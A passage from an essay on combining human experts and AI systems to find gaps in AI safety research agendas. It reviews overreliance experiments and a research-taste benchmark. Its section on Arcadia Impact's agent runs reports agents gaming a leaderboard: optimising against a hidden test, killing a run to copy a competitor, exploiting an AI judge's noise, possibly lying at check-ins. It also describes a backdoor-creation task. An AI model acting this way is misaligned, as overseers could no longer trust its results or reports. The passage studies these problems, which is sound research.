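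An experiment on code review comes closer to reviewing a research agenda. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, inserted 48 faults into 12 small programs and asked 29 professional developers to review them, working alone on some programs and starting from a GPT-4 review on others. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the inserted faults on average. Developers reported a median of 50% whether they started from these reviews or worked alone. With GPT-4's reviews, they reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. Together, the reviews that started from GPT-4's commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews.

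The formula for overlapping misses gives a rough estimate of this loss. If developers had found 50% of the faults alone and then merged their list with GPT-4's 42%, the combined list would have covered 71% of the faults if their misses were independent, or about 61% if the misses had a correlation of 0.4. The 50% they actually reported corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The calculation is approximate because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that reading GPT-4's review first kept the developers from contributing much of what they could have.

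The developers' confidence did not reflect how much they had found. In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a list of every inserted fault and told them that an AI system had written the list. These developers usually reported all the faults, but they rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5, only slightly above the 3.5 of those working alone. The study was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better model would miss fewer faults, but people might also have less reason to look for the ones it missed.

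Tufano and colleagues recommend consulting an AI review only after a manual one, but reviewers may not welcome that advice. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish firm generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one that responded only when they asked questions, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code.

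AI critics, models trained to point out faults in other models' work, raise a similar problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues of a code critic called CriticGPT. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments to find out which kinds of AI help cause overreliance. They asked people and an AI system to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users was accurate. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

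The AI system was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the system's confidence.

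The AI system was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% by majority vote. On these figures alone, there would be little reason to involve people at all. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore sent those sentences to people and kept the AI verdict on the rest. The gain from this confidence-based routing is the share of sentences that people judge, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

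$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (0.713 - 0.605) \approx 0.016$$

This raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

They then tested whether AI help would make people better at the hard sentences. One group of workers had no help, and nine others each saw a different selection of the AI system's output, with a warning that it could be misleading. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

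| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

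The 45% follows from the other numbers in its row and is not a published figure. Raters who saw the AI system's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so the raters' average score hid their overreliance. Adding a confidence score to the reasoning and verdict didn't prevent overreliance. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused it. The effect of a verdict alone came close to statistical significance but didn't reach it.

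Only the combination of search results and quotations improved accuracy significantly. It raised accuracy when the AI system was right and didn't lower it when the system was wrong. Raters shown the opposing arguments didn't over-rely on the system either, but Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the arguments, partly because there was so much text.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't make them rely less on the AI system. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Raters who had no help did better with the bonus on the sentences that the AI system got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts relied on it just as much with the bonus as without it.

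In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who were given search results and quotations was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Routing those sentences to these raters raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result. Practice may explain much of the improvement over 89.3%, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. When the researchers later compared raters who were all more practised, overall accuracy with routing was 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with the search results and quotations.

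The fullest form of help, which included verdicts and confidence scores, made practised raters less accurate. They were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, compared with 74.1% for practised raters without help. If alignment experts resemble these raters, seeing an AI system's conclusions would help them little and could make them less accurate.

### Do experts defer less?

Experts defer less than novices, but they still defer a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.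 The AI product was simulated, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes with real systems.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer multiple-choice questions, showed them an AI system's answer with its sources, then let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the AI system was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the AI system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Ideally both figures would be 100%, so these physicians relied too little on good advice at about the same rate as they relied too much on bad advice.

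Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI system's wrong one, but in only 2 of the 25 cases where they didn't. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control how convincing the sources were. Even so, the result suggests that evidence doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. It doesn't necessarily contradict Jain and colleagues' findings, because their raters saw quotations without a verdict, while the physicians saw sources attached to an answer.

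Experts may also benefit less from AI help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from AI systems helped less experienced physicians perform better, but not specialists. This fits what happened to Jain's raters as they gained practice.

A popular remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. Both Jain and colleagues and *Trusting the Tool* cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that this works. But it isn't a complete remedy, because the dermatology physicians all answered first and some still abandoned correct answers.

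One trial found no overall benefit from having experts give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterward scored 82%, a difference within the margin of error. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better.

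This is evidence against always having people go first when the aim is one good answer. The AI system alone scored slightly higher than either group, so physicians usually gained by moving towards its answer. But in a search for omissions, the human list is most valuable for the questions the AI system lacks. The code-review experiment measured something like this, but the trial didn't.

### Keeping the lists independent

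The code-review experiment is therefore the best reason for experts to write their list before seeing any AI suggestions. The dermatology study suggests that organisers should also let experts add questions to their list, but not delete any, once they have seen the AI lists. That way, if a persuasive AI list leads an expert to doubt a question, the team can still consider it at the ranking stage.

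Organisers should also withhold the human reviewers' list from the AI system instead of telling it to ignore the list. Everett and colleagues told their AI system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it used that answer anyway.

An AI system's own earlier judgements can bias it too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that when an AI system assessed several criticisms of the same paper in one conversation, its first assessment influenced the later ones. When an AI system marks an agenda's questions as "covered" or "not covered", starting a fresh session for each question would be safer, though the system would have to reread the material every time.

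People who check the "covered" verdicts should see the evidence before the verdict. Suppose the question is whether a model will lie when told to, and the AI system wrongly says that the deception tests in the Chen study answer it. The checker should read the question and a description of the tests, then write down what the tests measure before seeing the verdict and the AI system's explanation. The AI system still chooses the evidence, though, so a checker who reads only the experiment it cites won't notice a better one elsewhere.

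Explanations are safer for some judgements than for others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI system's output was easier than doing the task alone. Reviewers can fairly easily check whether one experiment answers one question, but a claim that nothing important is missing is much harder to check, so a fluent explanation of that claim may well do more harm than good.

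Teams could also rotate roles, with members taking turns writing lists, checking AI verdicts and working without AI help. None of these experiments tested rotation, but it would make habitual deference easier to detect. If the same person always checks the verdicts and nearly always agrees, the organisers can't tell whether the AI system is accurate or the person has stopped examining the verdicts. The unaided rounds would show whether the AI help was still useful, which Jain's results suggest can change as people gain experience.

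A more direct test is to plant some wrong "covered" verdicts among the real ones and count how many the checkers accept. Dratsch's experiment suggests planting them after a run of correct verdicts, when checkers have learned to trust the system. Organisers could also measure underreliance by using the checkers' first judgements, written without the AI verdict, to calculate the two rates that Chanda and colleagues used.

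Any trial of these rules should control for the benefit of taking a second look. Chanda and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of AI help from that of reconsidering the question. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of AI feedback for peer reviewers that is designed to avoid this problem. One group will receive the feedback, and the other will spend the same extra time reviewing without it. The trial will count unfounded criticisms and harmful changes of mind as well as the major problems that reviewers find.

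### Routing without a confidence score

Confidence-based routing is harder to transfer to an agenda review. Jain's method works because every sentence has a right answer and the AI system's confidence shows roughly where people can help. But an AI system can't report low confidence about a question it never thought of, so no score can direct people to an omission. If an expert and an AI system disagree about whether a missing question matters, they also have no right answer, such as a trained panel's verdict, to settle the dispute.

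Routing could still help with the "covered" verdicts, which are more like fact-checking. The team could run the AI system several times on each question and send people the questions on which the runs disagree. It should first test the system on questions with known answers, because a confidence score is useful only if it separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI system can produce a better human-AI team if its confidence scores do this well enough. An experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common supported the theory.

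Even good routing misses confident mistakes. Jain's figures imply that the AI system was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people, and the other 125, more than half, were among the sentences that nobody checked. An AI system with a consistent blind spot would give the same wrong verdict on every run and so appear confident. A team that uses routing should therefore also keep checking a random sample of the confident verdicts.

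### Experts who use AI every day

Having the experts write their list first prevents the AI lists in that review from influencing them, but their earlier use of AI still can. Many experts may already use AI systems daily to find papers, summarise results and plan projects. Over time, this could lead them to prioritise the same questions as those systems, which would make their lists less independent than they appear.

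The experiments above can't settle this, because they measure how AI help influences the task at hand rather than the effects of months of use. They do show that influence can develop quickly. The developers' reviews became less varied after they read a single AI review, and the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent work in which fluent AI help made people feel they understood a subject well while they learned the least.

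Jain's results are a little more encouraging. Raters without help were more accurate in the later rounds, even though some of them had worked with the AI system before. This doesn't show that their judgments were independent of the AI system's, because they could have made fewer mistakes overall while sharing more of the remaining ones with it.

The contest in the Chen study is also hard to interpret. The researchers' ideas were no more novel than the agents', perhaps because the researchers could use AI assistants to find papers. But people and agents who read the same literature could produce similar ideas even without that help.

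A review team could easily investigate this by asking its experts how they use AI in their research, then comparing their lists with the AI lists. If the heavy users' lists overlapped with the AI lists much more than the light users' did, that would be a warning sign, though differences in age or specialism might also explain the gap. In the meantime, organisers could recruit some experts who rarely use AI for research and ask everyone to write their first list offline. They could also take questions from research agendas written before language models became common, since AI assistants did not help choose what went into them, though these agendas will lack the newest problems.

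## Can reviewers tell which omissions matter?

Every agenda leaves out an unlimited number of questions, so a red team will list more than any programme could study, however carefully it keeps its lists independent. The Chen study didn't test whether its fixes work in Welsh, last for a thousand turns of conversation or hold up when the user claims to be a doctor. These gaps are real, but most gaps like them are unimportant. A red team is useful only if it puts the few serious gaps near the top of its report.

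Ranking omissions by importance is also hard to check. Anthropic describes the Chen programme as comparatively safe to automate because fixes can be tested against an objective benchmark. No benchmark can test whether a missing question matters, so ranking looks like one of the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### An experiment with 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closest to testing this step. They asked experienced safety researchers to judge research proposals, then measured how well AI models could predict the verdicts.

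Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It started from 93 that human researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and worked out questions that might have prompted them. One question was why defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in deployment. The model wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total. The filtering favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues say this made the proposals better but less novel.

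Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and stating their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had judged the same proposals but discussed them separately.

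| Preferences compared | Agreement with held-out researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Before discussion, the experts agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, but it seemed to help when a researcher was strongly confident afterward. The 83% figure for those cases comes from only 18 comparisons.

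The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. An AI system sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 32%, someone had misread the proposal, didn't know about earlier work, or found the text confusing, all of which a conversation can fix. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Disagreements about omissions will often be of this second kind, which is harder to resolve, because whether a missing question matters can depend on what future AI systems do.

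To build the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate expert accuracy at 77%.

That figure describes unusually clear cases. Each of the ten researchers scored about 54 proposals, which makes roughly 14,000 possible pairs, and only 166 pairs met the confidence and score requirements. One researcher supplied the verdicts for 38 of the final 92. A red team can't judge only the clearest 1% of comparisons, because it has to rank every gap.

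### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The others scored between 41% and 59%, which is consistent with guessing.

Even Fable 5's result could be largely luck. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. But the ranking changed when the researchers asked the models for their own opinions instead of predictions about a particular researcher. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and the much older Haiku 4.5 also reached 62%.

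The experts' lead is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and excluding them lowers the experts' estimated accuracy to 70%, compared with 62% for Fable 5.

The models had two faults that would affect an agenda review. The first was sensitivity to order. Swapping two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Fable 5's changed by about 4 points, no more than when it was asked the same question twice. A team can reduce this effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers, as Baig and colleagues did.

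The second fault was overvaluing how well a proposal answered its prompt. The instructions said to judge the ideas themselves, since all the proposals answered their prompts well enough. When two proposals shared a prompt, models still based 42% of their choices mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

This would be especially harmful in an agenda review, because the prompt would include the agenda. If a model with this fault were asked to rank the gaps in the Chen study, it might put an eleventh well-characterised failure with a good benchmark near the top, because that fits the programme's stated aim. It might rank the question of whether fixing such failures shows anything about scheming much lower, because that question challenges the aim. The red team would then report the gaps that the programme could most easily have found without it.

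As a precaution, the team can hide the agenda at the ranking stage, after confirming that each question is missing from it. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the average accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-prompt pairs rose from 29% to 47%. Hiding the prompt removed a harmful bias but left the models no better than chance.

The models were also poor at judging importance. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance judgments closely matched their own preferences but correlated only weakly with the experts' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty judgments correlated better with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), although novelty had little influence on the models' own choices. A team could therefore try using AI systems to point out unfamiliar questions while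 people judge importance.

### What a ranking would catch

To illustrate what these percentages could mean for a review, suppose a team lists 200 gaps, 10 of them serious, and the programme can study 20. Accuracy here is the chance that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen serious gap above a randomly chosen minor one. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the 20 highest-scoring gaps would include the following number of serious ones on average.

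| Accuracy | Serious gaps in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0 |
| 53% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.7 |
| 68% | 2.5 |
| 77% | 3.7 |
| 95% | 7.9 |

At 77%, the team would put more than twice as many serious gaps in the top 20 as at 60%, but would still leave most of them out. A programme could compensate by relying less on the ranking. If AARs could run cheap pilot studies on the top 60 gaps instead of the top 20, they would study about seven of the ten serious ones with the same reviewers.

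### What the experts' verdicts are worth

*TASTE* supports the conclusion that people have judgement that AI systems lack, as Africa argued about strategic judgement. The experts outperformed every model, and longer reasoning helped only one model consistently. But *TASTE* also supports the conclusion that experts barely agree about what is worth studying, so their ranking is weak evidence about which omissions matter.

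The benchmark can't settle this because it measures agreement with experts, not whether the research proved valuable. That gives people an advantage, because a model that correctly rates a question highly will lose marks if the whole field undervalues it. The proposals were also all written by AI, so the results may not apply to questions that people wrote.

The experts may also have had too little time to judge well. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal for both reading and discussion, and suspected that the models had too few resources as well. An expert who spent a day on a list of omissions might judge it much better.

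Low agreement doesn't have to mean that experts know nothing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 53% implies that *p* is about 62%. A majority vote of five such experts would be right about 72% of the time, so a larger panel could recover some useful information. Pooling may work less well in practice. When Baig and colleagues averaged strongly confident researchers' first scores with those of their partners, agreement with the held-out researchers was 57%, no better than before. Experts who share a bias would also agree more often without being right more often.

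A small blind trial in December 2025 gives another reason for caution. The team generated 40 proposals with AI and entered the two they liked best in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The selectors ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74, without noticing that either was AI-written. The AI system may simply have produced weak proposals, but the result also shows that a proposal one group of researchers likes can come last with another.

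The two conclusions are compatible. People probably rank safety research better than current models do, but not well enough for a programme to ignore everything below the cut-off.

### Judgement during real research

Studies of actual research projects avoid some of these problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in tabular data. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and a separate computing budget. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's work.

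The agents completed all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting ones.

The agents' difficulty with criticism is even more relevant to ranking omissions. They could get reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, both a human grader and an AI reviewer objected that the personas paper had studied hand-picked traits. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have reconsidered the research. A red team could fail in the same way if its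 report listed every serious omission but gave the programme no good reason to start with those.

Kirgis and colleagues are open about the study's limits. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Africa was one of the two graders, so the study isn't fully independent support for his argument. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

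Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is more favourable to AI. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' working sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of comparisons and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

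Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would be the better guide overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's moves were poor. Choosing the next step in a project is also a much narrower task than choosing the project. Anthropic still considers humans better at choosing which problems matter, though it thinks research taste may be another skill that AI systems acquire.

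*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (July 2026) tested whether models could anticipate the experiments needed to support a finding. An AI system split each of four safety papers into a main claim and supplementary claims, then hid the supplementary ones. Seven models each proposed up to 64 experiments per paper, and an AI judge checked whether any matched the hidden claims. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims from one paper but only two of seven from another. Results varied more between papers than between models, and Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers.

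In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden claims concerned one technique, inoculation prompting. Revealing the first of them didn't help the models much with the rest. An AI reviewer could similarly miss a whole group of related questions, even after someone pointed out one of them.

This is better evidence about finding questions than about ranking them. Even the best result, an average of 8.8 of 12 hidden claims, took 64 proposals, and someone without the original paper would still have had to pick out the good ones. A proposal that matched nothing could have been a good experiment the researchers never ran. A commenter worried about the small samples and noticed that the post wrongly described two models as having memorised one of the papers. The author ran another check, found no sign that they had, and promised a correction.

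### Scoring rankings against what happened later

The missing evidence is a record of how past rankings turned out. Human experts, AI systems and mixed teams could each rank the same list of omissions, with the same information and enough time to think. The organisers would seal the rankings, then check a few years later which omissions had mattered.

Zhong and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that compares AI proposals with each new cycle of published papers, but it can't credit a proposal for raising an important question that the whole field has neglected. Citation counts have the same problem, because an important question may attract few citations if hardly anyone works on it. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. They did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. A better measure would be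 whether answering the question changed a decision about training or release, or whether a later model showed the failure it concerned. Reviewers would already have stated which decision each gap might affect, so judges who hadn't seen the rankings could check whether it did.

The rankings would also affect the evidence used to judge them. A programme will mostly study the top-ranked gaps, so those will produce findings, while a serious gap near the bottom may stay unexamined and appear unimportant. To correct for this, the programme could also study a random sample of low-ranked gaps. In the example with 200 gaps and 77% accuracy, about 6 serious gaps would fall outside the top 20. A random sample of 20 from the remaining 180 would miss all 6 about half the time, so organisers would need to combine the results of many reviews to tell who ranks omissions best.

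## Do humans add coverage when AI output exceeds what they can read?

A team with good judgement can still fail because it can't read all the material. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, runs groups of four to six Claude agents that submit a couple of hundred pieces of work in about 16 hours. Someone who spent half an hour on each of 200 submissions would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read one run.

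Mathematicians faced this problem more publicly in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the release's 372 groups of related results, looking for reusable ideas rather than checking the proofs. A month after the release, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) said mathematicians were still trying to digest it.

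Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

### What happened to review at one company

The best record of how people respond to such volume is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

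| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. But the number of pull requests that received no human review rose roughly ninefold.

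Developers merged about the same share of pull requests and reversed a slightly smaller share. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. A research programme would have even less warning of a problem, because leaving a question unstudied doesn't create a change that someone later has to reverse.

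Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half, including on code with no detectable AI involvement. They treat the drop as only a sign of declining attention, because a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

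Arcadia found that people miss things when they supervise research at this pace. Its agents submit findings to a shared leaderboard, which scores them on data the agents can't see. The team copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and questions the copy to find out what the agent is doing. An AI judge then scores how closely the agent's goal matches what the researcher wanted.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it incoherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins revealed several small cheats. One agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the scores were mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result, much like the resubmissions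 in the Chen study.

In another run, the agents' task was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that survives further training. They reached the top of the metric almost immediately, so they invented harder metrics and used them to find a method that worked. The team considered this by far its most successful run, but the agents' descriptions became increasingly hard to understand. One late submission's title had an even more cryptic opening, followed by "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

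A commenter suggested having the agent submit instructions that a separate agent must follow, and scoring it on the result. This would make the instructions complete, as the frozen mini-papers in the Chen study are meant to be. But they might not be readable, because another AI may understand jargon that a person can't.

The third task was to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. An AI judge scored the resulting blog post, and the agents soon learned to exploit the noise in its scores. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team reran the task with a different model, and the researcher dismissed the entire rerun. But the check-ins found stretches of real research. For example, one agent had collected data from an alignment forum after a restart, though it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

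The researchers' impressions were therefore wrong in both directions. The Arcadia team worries that someone with a view of how a run went will ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. An outside list offers some protection because people write its questions before forming a view of the results.

The check-ins are imperfect evidence, since an agent can lie when questioned. A commenter argued that the submissions are stronger evidence than the answers because they record behaviour. The team also chose the three runs to illustrate its lessons, so they can't show how common these problems are.

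### What a sample can find

Reading a random sample works well for finding common flaws, for the same reason that spot-checking verdicts does. If 1% of papers share a flaw, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including at least one flawed paper. That chance is about the same whether there are 10,000 papers or a million. But if only one of 10,000 papers has the flaw, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and a reviewer would have to read 9,500 papers to have a 95% chance.

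Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error in one manuscript from OpenAI's mathematics release also undermined two others that depended on it, and that OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. A random sample of 100 of the 722 manuscripts would have had only a 14% chance of including the one with the original error.

Bodkin and colleagues propose using random audits to test whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose pieces of research and question the staff, who would have to explain the work without AI help. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Auditors could also ask what the staff had decided not to test. That might reveal studies that someone considered and dropped, but not questions that never occurred to anyone. Nobody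 has tried these audits yet.

A question that is missing from the work will not appear in any sample of it. Reading a sample might give a reviewer the idea for the question, but someone still has to search all of the work to confirm that it is missing.

That search can be short if the reviewer knows what to look for. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the release doesn't solve any of the five remaining Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A reviewer with a list of the five could search the release for them without reading hundreds of proofs, and would still have only five answers to check if the release were ten times larger.

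The same is true of an agenda review. If the outside list has 300 questions, the AI system returns 300 verdicts, whether the programme has produced a hundred papers or a hundred thousand. People have at most 300 verdicts to check and 300 gaps to rank, so their work grows only with the length of the list. The AI system does the work that grows with the programme's output.

There is also some evidence that people would add questions to the list. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked experts and AI models to identify the limitations of papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. This suggests that several experts could widen a list more than several models would, although an AI model judged the overlap, and finding the limitations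 of one paper is easier than finding the gaps in a programme.

### When "covered" rests on thin work

This argument relies on the AI system's verdicts, some of which will be wrong. The mathematics release shows how a mistake could happen. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the five unsolved prize problems, says that the interesting zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one manuscript contains a claimed proof that part of the region off this line has none of these zeros. An AI system that found this manuscript might mark the hypothesis as "covered", even though the result would leave the hypothesis open if the proof were correct.

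More output makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose that a programme hasn't answered a question, but that *n* of its papers touch on it. If the AI system has a 1% chance of mistaking any one of them for an answer, independently of the others, it will wrongly mark the question "covered" with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

That is 10% for ten papers, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A larger body of work makes a reviewer more likely to find a common flaw, and by the same arithmetic makes an AI system more likely to find a false answer. The real increase would probably be slower, because a system that correctly rejects one paper will tend to reject similar ones. Still, people reviewing a larger programme may have more false verdicts to check without having more verdicts overall.

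The team could ask the AI system to pick the strongest experiment for each question, then have a fresh session judge only that experiment. This would help if the two sessions made different mistakes. But the experiment that looks strongest out of 300 is also the most likely to be overrated.

### How well AI systems audit science

Nobody seems to have measured how accurately AI systems judge whether a research programme covers a question. Researchers have measured how well these systems find errors in scientific papers, and some of those errors resemble wrongly concluding that a question is covered.

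In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. The highest overall score was 70.6% on the astrophysics papers, from Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, and 81.1% on the machine learning papers, from GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Most of the reviewers raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. The table shows the highest score for each type of error.

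| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General problems, such as contradictions | 82% | 84% |
| Misrepresented citations | 47% | 60% |

Checking a citation is the closest of these tasks to judging coverage, because the reviewer has to decide whether research supports a claim made about it. AI reviewers also did worst on this task. In astrophysics, the 47% came from Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, and no other system got above 27%. The gap disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models' training data already covered more of the literature. It wouldn't cover an AAR's latest work, so a team should make the AI system read each experiment in full before giving a verdict.

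The share of errors found also depends heavily on the model and prompt. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the astrophysics papers from 37% to 53%.

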